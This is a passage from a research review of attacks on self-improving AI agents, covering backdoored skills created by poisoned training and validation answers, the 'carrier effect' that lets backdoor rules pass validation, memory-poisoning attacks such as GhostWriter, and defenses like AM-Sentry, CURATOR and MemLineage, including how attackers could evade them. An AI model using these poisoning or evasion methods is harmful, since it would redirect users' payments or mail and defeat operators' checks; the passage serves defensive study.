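The attacker in Koh and colleagues' study could be an outside contributor to a shared dataset. Each poisoned task contains a trigger and has the payload as its reference answer, so an agent that answers correctly fails the task. When the optimizer analyzes these failures, it finds that questions with the trigger seem to require the payload, and it may write that down as a rule.

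In an earlier study, *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found that systems that improve prompts were substantially more vulnerable to manipulated feedback than to malicious queries. Manipulated feedback raised the attack success rate by up to 48 percentage points.

### Three backdoored skills

The main experiment used SearchQA, a benchmark of short-answer questions that come with search-engine snippets. In each of three runs, 120 of the 400 training questions (30%) were poisoned. The 100 validation and 200 test questions were clean. GPT-5.6 Luna served as both the agent and the optimizer.

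The rule entered the final skill in every run. The table shows on how many of the 200 test questions the agent produced the payload, and how many clean questions it answered correctly.

| Run | Payload with the trained trigger | Payload on clean questions | Payload with two similar triggers | Clean questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0 | 106 and 131 | 169 |
| 2 | 200 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 165 |
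| 3 | 200 | 0 | 200 and 200 | 164 |

None of the validation questions contained the trigger, so the gate measured only clean utility.

The rule's wording largely determined which other triggers worked. The second skill's rule named the exact trigger, while the third skill's rule covered similar triggers as well. A tester who tried a similar trigger would have found the third backdoor immediately but almost certainly missed the second.

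Koh and colleagues trained an unpoisoned skill for comparison only in the first run. It answered 171 of the 200 clean questions correctly, against 169 for the poisoned skill, or 85.5% against 84.5%. If the two scores came from independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.855 × 0.145 / 200 + 0.845 × 0.155 / 200) ≈ 3.6 percentage points

The one-point gap is well within that. Both skills answered the same questions, which can make the comparison more precise, but this doesn't change the conclusion. The gap would be the strongest evidence of a real difference if the skills differed on only two questions and the unpoisoned skill got both right. Even then, if the skills were equally good, one or the other would get both right half the time.

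The backdoor may still have reduced performance. The 95% confidence interval from the independent-sample calculation runs from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 6. The other two runs have no unpoisoned skill to compare with.

The poisoned skill also performed better than the one SkillOpt started with. In a separate evaluation, the first run's skill answered 174 of 200 clean questions correctly, compared with 156 for the starting skill. A customer who tested the agent with both skills would have seen accuracy rise by nine percentage points and had good reason to install the update.

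The attack was much less reliable with other triggers and payloads. In the main experiment, the payload shared wording with the trigger. Koh and colleagues also tried three combinations in which the payload was unrelated to the trigger, running each three times. Only one of the nine final skills contained a rule that gave the exact payload. In most of the others, the optimizer wrote about the trigger but left out the payload.

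### The carrier effect

A backdoor rule that applies only to triggered questions shouldn't change the score on clean ones. If the rule is proposed alone, the edited skill should tie with the current one, and SkillOpt should reject it. But SkillOpt accepts or rejects all the edits in a round together, so a useful edit can raise the score enough for the backdoor to be accepted with it. Koh and colleagues call this the carrier effect.

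To isolate it, they took the starting skill, a useful edit and a version of the backdoor rule reworded not to affect ordinary answers. They tested each combination ten times on 40 clean questions. A combination passed if it scored above 17.5%.

| Version tested | Average score | Times it passed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting skill | 17.00% | 3 of 10 |
| With the backdoor rule | 17.00% | 3 of 10 |
| With the useful edit | 37.25% | 10 of 10 |
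| With both | 37.75% | 10 of 10 |

The useful edit raised the score by about 20 points, and the backdoor rule passed validation every time it came with that edit. Removing the rule from the combined version changed the average score by half a point, or a fifth of one question.

The scores are low because the researchers deliberately chose questions that the starting skill answered inconsistently. Clean edits from an actual SkillOpt round had a smaller effect, raising the backdoor rule's pass rate from 5 in 10 to 9 in 10.

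In the first row of the table, the starting skill passed three times without any change because the agent's answers vary between runs. A backdoor rule could therefore also pass by luck, even on its own. If the optimizer proposed the rule in five rounds, and it had an independent 30% chance of passing each time, the probability of it passing at least once would be about 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). The chance would usually be lower with questions that the agent answers more consistently.

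Koh and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, a defense that retests each candidate with one edit left out at a time. With four edits and 100 validation tasks, this would take 400 extra task attempts per round. A system that kept only edits whose removal lowered the score would tend to reject the backdoor rule, but it would also reject a legitimate rule for a rare situation missing from the validation set. *GraphSkillAA* (2026) may be the closest existing design. It validates changes to individual parts of a skill and can reverse them, but it is meant to improve skills, not to stop attacks.

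### Poisoned validation answers

In a smaller experiment, the attacker could also poison the answers the gate used. The training set had 100 questions, 10 of them poisoned. With a clean validation set, the optimizer wrote the exact rule several times, but no version containing it beat the current skill. When 5, 10 or 20 of the 100 validation answers were poisoned, the rule passed and remained in the final skill.

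The optimizer has no access to the validation answers when it reflects on failures, so it can't learn the rule from them. Poisoned validation answers instead raise the score of a version that already contains the rule. With 10 of them, the winning version scored 77%. It gave the payload on all 10 poisoned questions and answered 67 of the 90 clean ones correctly. The version it replaced had scored 70%. If that older version never gave the payload, it had answered 70 clean questions correctly, and the gate selected a skill that was slightly worse on clean questions.

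Koh and colleagues ran each level of validation poisoning only once, so the results don't establish how the chance of success rises with the number of poisoned answers. They also don't show that a clean validation set will stop an attack with few poisoned training answers. In a wider set of 16 single runs, which varied the size of the training set and the share poisoned, the rule passed in 12. It passed in all eight runs with at least 20% poison and in four of the eight with less. With 100 training questions, the attack succeeded with 5 poisoned answers but failed with 10. Luck evidently matters at these levels, since it affects which edits the optimizer writes and combines, and the score they have to beat.

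### The failure on spreadsheets

The same attack failed completely on SpreadsheetBench, where the agent follows written instructions to edit a workbook. The payload was an extra value in a particular cell, and the agent still had to complete the original task. Koh and colleagues poisoned 20 of the 80 training tasks in each of three runs. They also ran an attack based on *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning*, in which the attacker asks the agent to write the value but doesn't change the reference answers.

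| Condition | Final skills with the exact rule | Payload on triggered tasks | Clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | none | 0 of 120 | 88 of 120 |
| Malicious requests | 0 of 3 | 0 of 120 | 81 of 120 |
| Poisoned training answers | 0 of 3 | 0 of 120 | 76 of 120 |

Even when a quarter of the validation answers were poisoned too, none of the final skills contained the exact rule. One skill from the malicious requests kept a more general version of the rule, but it never produced the payload in testing.

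The optimizer had all the information it needed, because the trigger, the value and the cell appeared in all 144 groups of results that included a poisoned task. Koh and colleagues traced the failure to two later steps.

Reflection removed the details because SkillOpt's instructions tell the optimizer to write general lessons and not to copy task-specific values such as cell addresses. In three sampled groups, one from each run, the optimizer never proposed the exact rule. With that one instruction changed to let it keep details that recurred across tasks, it proposed the rule in all three groups.

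Ranking then removed the edits in two of the three modified runs. In one run, the exact rule survived merging in all eight rounds but never appeared in a candidate skill. The researchers put the rule back by hand in one round, and the validation score rose from 45% to 70%. Ten of the 40 validation tasks were poisoned. The new version produced the payload on all ten but completed the original task on only seven, so the poisoned tasks could account for at most 17.5 of the 25 points gained.

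In the third modified run, the merged list was short enough to fit the edit budget, so SkillOpt skipped the ranking. The rule entered the skill and passed validation. The agent then wrote the payload in 32 of 40 triggered workbooks and in none of 40 clean ones. It also completed the original task in only 21 of the triggered workbooks. Koh and colleagues don't count this as a successful attack because they had changed SkillOpt to get this result.

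Neither obstacle was designed for security. The instruction to generalize also applied to the question-answering tasks, where it didn't stop the main attack. A stricter ban on specific values could remove legitimate rules, such as a company's requirement to put the date in a certain cell.

Spreadsheet skills can still be poisoned. *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* reports success rates of 32% to 62% on SpreadsheetBench through SkillOpt, depending on the model. Those tests used other models and a different payload, and half of the training records contained the attack. The attacker's requests were also more elaborate than those Koh and colleagues used. In the original study, simpler requests averaged 6% to 21% success across three benchmarks with one model, compared with 46% for the full attack.

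Koh and colleagues also had to discard some apparent successes. In an early test, the agent could open files from the experiment that contained the payload, and it seemed to act on the backdoor. The effect disappeared when they ran the agent in an isolated workspace.

### Reading and deleting the rule

The backdoors in the question-answering skills were written in plain language. The three final skills were 629 to 1,562 words long, and anyone who read one could have found a passage telling the agent to ignore the question and give a fixed response. Deleting that passage from the first skill reduced payload responses from 200 to 0 and left clean accuracy at 174 of 200. Koh and colleagues didn't repeat the deletion on the other two skills from the main experiment, but it also worked on a skill with an unrelated payload.

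This gives a buyer an advantage over someone with a backdoored model, who has no passage to delete. SkillOpt also makes review easier because it records each edit it accepts, and it accepted only one to four per skill in the examples that Yang and colleagues examined. However, two of the three backdoor rules were in the protected section for longer-term lessons, so SkillOpt's own later edits couldn't remove them.

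Koh and colleagues do not show that reviewers would catch such rules in practice. They knew which passage to delete, and they report no test in which a person or a model had to find it. In Kozyrev and colleagues' study, a maintainer who reviewed skills found useful project knowledge mixed with unnecessary general advice, but the maintainer was assessing usefulness, and nobody had planted anything in the skills.

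Two other studies offer limited evidence that reviewing text can work:

- *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) tested a model on 68 edits to skills. It correctly judged whether an edit made the skill more or less inclined to seek data in 91.2% of cases, compared with 63.2% for fixed text-matching rules. The model had to judge only this one trait.
- Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, had a model read each new skill along with its history and delete unsafe passages. Harm in later, harmless tasks fell from 21.3% to 4.0%. Their system also ranked skills by risk and retired those linked to harm, so reading the text may account for only part of the improvement.

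The harmful passages in Mao and colleagues' study described obviously dangerous actions, such as sending a project's private settings to an outside address. A subtler rule could look like good advice. SkillPoison's rules, for example, are correct for some tasks, so a reviewer would need to know which tasks they are wrong for to catch them. Ying and colleagues likewise found that a language model judge flagged far fewer of the finished skills than of the poisoned records used to create them.

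Using a model trained for safety classification doesn't reliably replace review. When *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks* tested such models as both agent and optimizer, the attack's success rate fell from 53.9% to 43.3% with a 20-billion-parameter model but rose from 47.8% to 51.7% with a larger one.

Based on their work on PoisonedEvolution, Chen and colleagues argue that defenses must also control which evidence can become an instruction. For SkillOpt, that would include checking the reference answers before training. In the main experiment, 120 of the 400 training questions had the same answer, which a simple count would have revealed.

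A more general check would have a separate model answer each training question from its snippets, and a person would review every question where the model's answer differed from the one in the training data. If that model were as accurate as the unpoisoned skill, its answers would differ from about 41 of the 280 clean ones. They should also differ from nearly all of the 120 poisoned ones, provided the model had no access to the attacker's rule. The person would review about 160 questions, roughly three-quarters of them poisoned. Koh and colleagues did not test this check, and it would be harder to apply to tasks with several acceptable answers.

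## Defenses inside the memory store

A person can review a skill once before installing it, but a memory store changes whenever the agent works, so its defenses have to run continuously and mostly without human help. A system can screen records before saving them, rank stored records partly by origin, limit which records reach the model, or block sensitive actions that depend on untrusted records. Each of these defenses can cause the agent to lose useful memories or fail tasks it would otherwise complete.

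### Screening before storage

In the simplest defense, a language model reads each record before the agent saves it. Torres, Shrestha and Misra tested this in *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), using simulated office assistants that read email and calendar invitations. In their attack, GhostWriter, an outsider sends a message with a false claim, for example that a colleague has a new email address. The agent saves the claim and later sends the colleague's mail to the attacker. Across five memory systems and four language models, the agents saved the false content about 98% of the time, and it changed their later behavior about 60% of the time.

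Existing prompt-injection detectors were a poor defense. DataFilter, a model trained for this purpose, caught none of the GhostWriter messages. PromptArmor, which did best in Dash and colleagues' comparison, caught 85% of the messages that contained instructions but only 6% of those that contained a politely worded false claim.

Torres and colleagues therefore built AM-Sentry, which sets a policy on what an agent may remember. Its most lenient version asks a model only whether a record will be useful. The middle version asks for four scores between 0 and 1: the record's usefulness u, the reliability of its information r, how well the system can identify its origin o, and its type t, which is highest for instructions. It saves the record if

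0.6u + 0.4r > 0.4 and t(1 − o) < 0.6

Under this rule, a model can save a stranger's false address even if it scores the information's reliability at zero. The scoring guide sets t at 0.1 for contact information and 0 for a plain fact, so the second quantity can't exceed 0.1 for a changed address, however doubtful the sender. If the model rates the address as essential (u = 1), the first quantity is at least 0.6, and a model that follows the guide would save the address.

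In the strict version, a model scores the record on a seven-item checklist. One item covers how far the record could change the agent's behavior, for instance by redirecting messages, and a bad score on that item alone is enough to reject the record. A second model then checks the scores and the source details for signs that the message manipulated the first model.

| Screening policy | Poisoned records admitted |
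|---|---|
| A-MAC, an earlier system that considers only usefulness | 84% on average |
| AM-Sentry, lenient | About 80% with DeepSeek, 97% with GPT-5.4-mini |
| AM-Sentry, middle | 70–84% with Gemini, 71% at best with GPT-5.4-mini |
| AM-Sentry, strict | 15% on average with those three models, 77% with Llama 3.1 8B |

The strict policy depends on a capable model. AM-Sentry can screen memories again when the agent retrieves them. With both screens in place, attacks succeeded less than 12% of the time on average with the first three models and 20% of the time with Llama.

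To measure the loss of useful memory, Torres and colleagues had each agent process a simulated work week under each policy, then recall facts and carry out tasks. In the memory system A-MEM, the strict policy or the retrieval screen typically lowered the similarity between the agent's answers and reference answers by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. This loss is small, given that a genuine change of address can redirect mail just as a false one can. But the study tested answers about one simulated week and did not measure the share of harmless records that the policy rejected, so it could have missed the loss of a rarely needed memory.

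None of the attackers in these tests knew about AM-Sentry. Torres and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who did might get around both the checklist and the retrieval screen, so the 12% figure could be too optimistic.

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares memories with one another instead of judging each alone. According to *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026), the system checks whether related memories agree and keeps a separate store of lessons from past mistakes. Torres and colleagues object that the comparison only works on memories that contain reasoning, not on plain facts such as email addresses. It would also be unreliable when most of the related memories are false, a weakness it shares with voting in a knowledge base.

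### Usefulness and origin in one score

A system can go on judging a record after saving it. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Improve*, designed a system called CURATOR for agents that run on small devices with little memory. It gives each record a score:

score = (value − λ · harm) / size

A record's value is high if the agent is likely to retrieve it, if it seems to help, and if it is much shorter than the episode it came from. CURATOR has no answer key, so it estimates helpfulness from how consistent the agent's answers are when the agent uses the record. A false record could therefore look helpful if it leads the agent to the same wrong answer every time.

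The harm term has two parts. One penalizes records that are too specific to an episode unlike the agent's current work. The other penalizes doubtful provenance, based on where the record came from, how often it has reinforced itself across sessions, and how much it resembles an injected command. The weight λ sets how much harm counts against value.

For example, suppose two records are the same size. The genuine one has a value of 0.5 and a harm of 0.1, and the poisoned one has a value of 0.9 and a harm of 0.95. If λ is 0, the poisoned record ranks higher, with a score of 0.9 against 0.5. If λ is 1, the genuine record scores 0.4 and the poisoned one scores −0.05, so a system that requires a positive score would reject the poisoned record.

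The agent uses this score to decide which records to keep when space runs out, which to share with other agents, and which to accept from them. Wu and colleagues tested the score on sequences of tasks whose later episodes conflicted with earlier ones. They added four poisoned records modeled on PoisonedRAG, MemoryGraft and MINJA, and measured how often the injected content succeeded on the attacker's chosen queries.

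| Memory policy | Injection success | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every record | 0.75 | 0.528 |
| Score with no harm term | 0.79 | 0.557 |
| Score with no provenance term | 0.75 | 0.604 |
| Full score | 0.00 | 0.605 |

A scorer based only on usefulness was no safer than keeping everything. Adding a provenance term to the score stopped the attack with no measurable loss of accuracy. For every number of poisoned records from 2 to 15, the attack's success rate stayed near 0.8 without the provenance term and was zero with it. Too large a penalty discards useful memories, and accuracy began to fall once λ exceeded 4.

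Wu and colleagues explain that the zero is "structural rather than statistical". Every poisoned record in the test had to go through the admission check, which scored them all below the threshold. The result therefore doesn't show that the agent would resist a poisoned record already in its memory. Someone with access to the stored files could add a record without going through the check. CURATOR has some protection against poison that gets in, because it regularly clears low-scoring records, which cut the presence of such poison to one-fifth within three rounds.

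A real MINJA attack would be harder to stop than the imitation in this test, because an accurate origin tag would identify the false record as the agent's own work. In the closest test, the attacker forged that tag, and injection success rose from zero to 0.30 with fifteen poisoned records. This is still well below the 0.75 that four records achieved against an unprotected store, probably because the forged records still lost points for resembling commands.

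That part of the check may also be easy to avoid. Genuine advice from another agent also comes from outside, and CURATOR accepts it because it doesn't sound like a command and hasn't reinforced itself. A false fact written in the same neutral tone might pass for the same reason, as GhostWriter's polite messages passed PromptArmor. Wu and colleagues don't report separate results for poison written as plain fact.

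CURATOR was also tested on physical hardware, with two computers controlling robot arms and a third acting as a hub. Injection success between the machines was 0.02 to 0.03 with the provenance check and 0.62 to 0.64 without it. The check still prevented most injections, but it did not reduce their success to zero as it had in the earlier tests.

### Limits on what reaches the model

A false record does no harm until it reaches the model, so a system can also restrict what the model receives. PoisonedRAG worked partly because planted texts filled nearly all of the five retrieval places for each question. A retrieval cap, the subject of a 2026 paper by Arulnidhi Karunanidhi, limits the share of those places that any one source can occupy. With five places and a 20% cap, each source gets at most one, no matter how many records it has supplied or how closely they match the question.

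A cap relies on the system identifying sources correctly, though nobody has to judge whether a record is true. An attacker with five accounts could still fill all five places. If the system treated whoever wrote a record as its source, it would attribute all of MINJA's records to the agent, and the cap would restrict the agent's genuine records along with the false ones. A single false record could also succeed when the other records don't address the question, as in Poisoned Playbooks.

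A per-source cap can also exclude useful passages from honest sources. If a user asks about a contract, the five most useful passages may all come from that contract, and a 20% cap would replace four of them with less relevant text.

Another option is to give untrusted records less weight in retrieval. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MEMBRANE*, tested this on the memory of a safety filter that decides whether a request reaches a language model. Each entry describes a kind of harmful request to block and similar harmless requests to allow. The filter learns new entries from experience, so an attacker may be able to make it learn incorrect ones.

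They ran separate tests for whether poisoning could get harmful requests through the filter and whether it could make the filter refuse harmless ones. The table gives the results at a poisoning rate of 20%.

| Attacker | Harmful requests let through | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 10.8% |
| Controls only the feedback that the filter learns from | 2.5% | 15.4% |
| Writes entries directly into the store | 2.1% | 32.1% |
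| Writes directly, but unvetted entries count for one-tenth | 2.1% | 10.8% |

The attacker who controlled only the feedback increased the share of harmful requests that got through by only 0.4 percentage points, or about one extra request in 250. Poisoned entries came up in fewer than 8% of retrievals, and a second model removed 33% to 40% of those entries before they reached the filter. The retrieved entries are also only advice, which the filter can ignore.

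With write access, the attack made the filter refuse almost a third of harmless requests, far more than without it. Giving unvetted entries less weight brought refusals back to their original level, and retrieval returned none of the poisoned entries.

The ranking formula may explain why this worked so well. Membrane ranks entries by similarity times weight, and its similarity scale gives 0.5 to an entry whose embedding is unrelated to the request. An unvetted entry with a weight of 0.1 can score at most 0.1, even if it matches the request perfectly, so it would rank below nearly every vetted entry, including irrelevant ones. Legitimate new lessons would rank just as low until someone vetted them, and the poisoning test doesn't measure that loss.

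Choi and colleagues didn't test an attacker who also knows the filter's instructions and can write entries to exploit them. Their results are only indirect evidence about an agent's working memory, where a retrieved record may determine the next action.

The most drastic limit is to withhold all stored memories from the agent. Ouyang and Hou tested a simplified version. It blocked all three of their memory attacks, but the agent also failed all four harmless tasks that needed its memory.

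### Blocking an action by its ancestry

MemLineage, Ouyang and Hou's own system, lets the agent read untrusted memories but refuses sensitive actions that depend on them. Like a sandbox for skills, it concentrates on what the agent does. It has four main parts:

- **Signatures.** Whoever writes an entry signs its content, origin and trust label, which exposes any later change to them.
- **An append-only log.** The system adds a hash of each new entry to a log and never removes one. Deleting an entry adds a note of the deletion, so nobody can quietly rewrite the store's history.
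- **A derivation graph.** When the agent writes a new memory, the graph links it to the memories that were in the model's input. Each link has a weight between 0 and 1 for how strongly the older memory influenced the new one.
- **An action gate.** Before a payment, an email or another sensitive action, the gate looks up the memories behind the details of that action and checks their labels.

Labels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for external. A new memory takes the least trusted label among the memories that strongly influenced it:

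label of new memory = highest label among parents whose link weight exceeds τ

Suppose τ is 0.3 and a web page falsely claims that a supplier has a new bank account. The agent saves the page's text, and MemLineage labels it external. The agent writes a summary of news about its suppliers, including the account number, and signs it with its valid key. The summary is still labeled external because its link to the page has a weight of 0.9, which is above τ. A week later, the agent uses the summary to write a payment checklist. This link has a weight of 0.63, so the checklist also inherits the label.

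When the user asks the agent to pay the supplier, the agent retrieves only the checklist and proposes a transfer to the false account. A system that checked only signatures would allow the payment because the agent had written the checklist. MemLineage refuses it because the account number came from a memory derived from an external source.

If a trusted invoice contains the supplier's account number, the gate can also replace the false number with that one and let the payment go ahead. If the only evidence is external, the gate still blocks the payment.

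The graph might also help with repairs, during which agents in MemSecBench often lost genuine records. With a complete graph, an operator could find the records derived from a false page instead of guessing which ones to delete.

### Tests of MemLineage

Ouyang and Hou first ran three scripted attacks. Two were modeled on AgentPoison and MemoryGraft, and in the third, the agent rewrites a false claim in a summary. All three succeeded without a defense. Signatures alone stopped only the AgentPoison version, and MemLineage stopped all three. A script determined the agent's behavior in these tests, so the results show that the rules work as designed, but not how often they would work in practice.

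A more informative test used live models. The agent summarized an outside vendor's document in one session and retrieved only the summary in the next. With GPT-5.3-Codex, it took the sensitive action in 5 of 20 trials without a defense and in none of 20 with MemLineage. With so few trials, the true rate under MemLineage could still be as high as 16% at 95% confidence.

They also tested the gate on six banking attacks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for agents that use tools. They set up the agent to trust instructions in tool results. All six attacks succeeded without a defense and with signatures alone, and none succeeded with MemLineage.

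| Response of the gate | Attacks that succeeded | Original tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Refuse the action | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Remove untrusted text and retry | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Substitute trusted details | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

Refusing the attacker's payment didn't help the agent make the right one. The agent completed more tasks when untrusted text was removed and it tried again, but the gate blocked 31 actions over the six runs because the agent kept returning to the same malicious payment. When trusted details were substituted instead, the agent completed as many tasks and the gate blocked only four actions. AgentDojo has no memory that persists between sessions, so these runs test the gate but not the derivation graph. The trusted details also came from the benchmark's own correct answers, whereas a real system would need a reliable source for them.

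MemLineage can be more selective than a gate that blocks every sensitive action whenever untrusted text is in view. In a scripted comparison on 13 actions with both trusted and untrusted material in view, the gate blocked all 13. MemLineage's checks on individual details let nine proceed safely and kept the attacker's values out of all 13.

### Attackers who know about the graph

Ouyang and Hou identify three ways for an attacker to get past the default settings:

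- **A missing link.** If the agent writes a memory without recording the page it came from, the memory has no parent and counts as trusted.
- **A weak link.** An attacker can arrange for trusted material to appear to have had more influence than the false page. With τ at 0.3, a link weight of 0.2 let the action through, while a weight of 0.5 led the gate to block it.
- **A long chain.** In the example above, the link weight fell from 0.9 to 0.63. If it continues to shrink by 30% at each step, the fifth link has a weight of about 0.22, which is below the threshold, and the external label disappears.

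Each attack succeeded under the default settings, while none of the three original scripted attacks did. Stricter settings blocked all three new attacks. These settings block sensitive actions based on memories without parents, count every recorded link to an untrusted memory, and lower the threshold for memories that have been summarized several times. The rule against memories without parents also blocked one of the four harmless tasks, which was to send an email based on a reminder the user had saved directly.

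The system could avoid estimating influence by giving every memory in the model's input a weight of one. The external label would then last through a long chain of memories, but an agent that often has web pages in its input could end up labeling much of its own work as external. A language model can estimate influence more selectively, but it has to read the attacker's text to do so. Ouyang and Hou format that text as data and tell the model not to follow it, which reduces but doesn't eliminate the risk of manipulation.

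Running time is unlikely to be an obstacle. Writing an entry took about 0.2 milliseconds, and checking eight retrieved entries took about 0.7 milliseconds. These figures exclude the extra language model call for each new memory when the system uses a language model to estimate influence.

### Authentic and true

A signature establishes that a record is authentic, meaning that it comes from its stated source and nobody has altered it since. It does not establish that the record is true, because a source can sign a false statement.

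This matters most when someone buys a memory. Suppose a dishonest seller signs a record that gives a false account number for a supplier. If the buyer has registered the seller as a trusted source, the signature is valid, the record has no external ancestor, and MemLineage allows a payment to that account. The certificates of origin in the proposed memory markets have the same limit. If the buyer instead treats the seller as external, MemLineage blocks the payment, but it also stops the seller's honest records from authorizing sensitive actions.

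CURATOR also lets a dishonest seller exaggerate how useful a record is. When an agent receives a record from another agent, it calculates the harm score itself but accepts the sender's figures for how helpful the record is and how much the sender condensed it. Wu and colleagues argue that a record resembling a command is rejected however useful the sender claims it is. But if a record is neutrally worded and has a low harm score, an exaggerated usefulness figure could get it accepted when it would otherwise be rejected.

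A true record can also go out of date. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that saves a correct travel plan, leaves its team, and returns after the others have changed the hotel. The old plan is authentic and was accurate when saved. TRACE checks each saved item against later changes before the agent can act on it. In one set of tests, it kept 92.6% to 98.3% of the valid information and rejected 98.4% to 99.5% of the invalid information. It also checks provenance separately, but Xiong and colleagues say this check doesn't certify that a source's statement is true. Their work concerns honest changes, so it provides no evidence about an attacker who invents a later update.

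To check whether a signed claim is true, a system needs evidence that the claimant doesn't control. MemLineage can require such evidence for individual details, for example by accepting a payment's recipient only from a trusted bill or a fresh request by the user. A memory seller could then influence which supplier the agent recommends but not where the money goes. The buyer would have to write such a rule for every detail that could do serious harm. Many useful memories, such as advice on how to negotiate with a supplier, also have no trusted source to compare them with.
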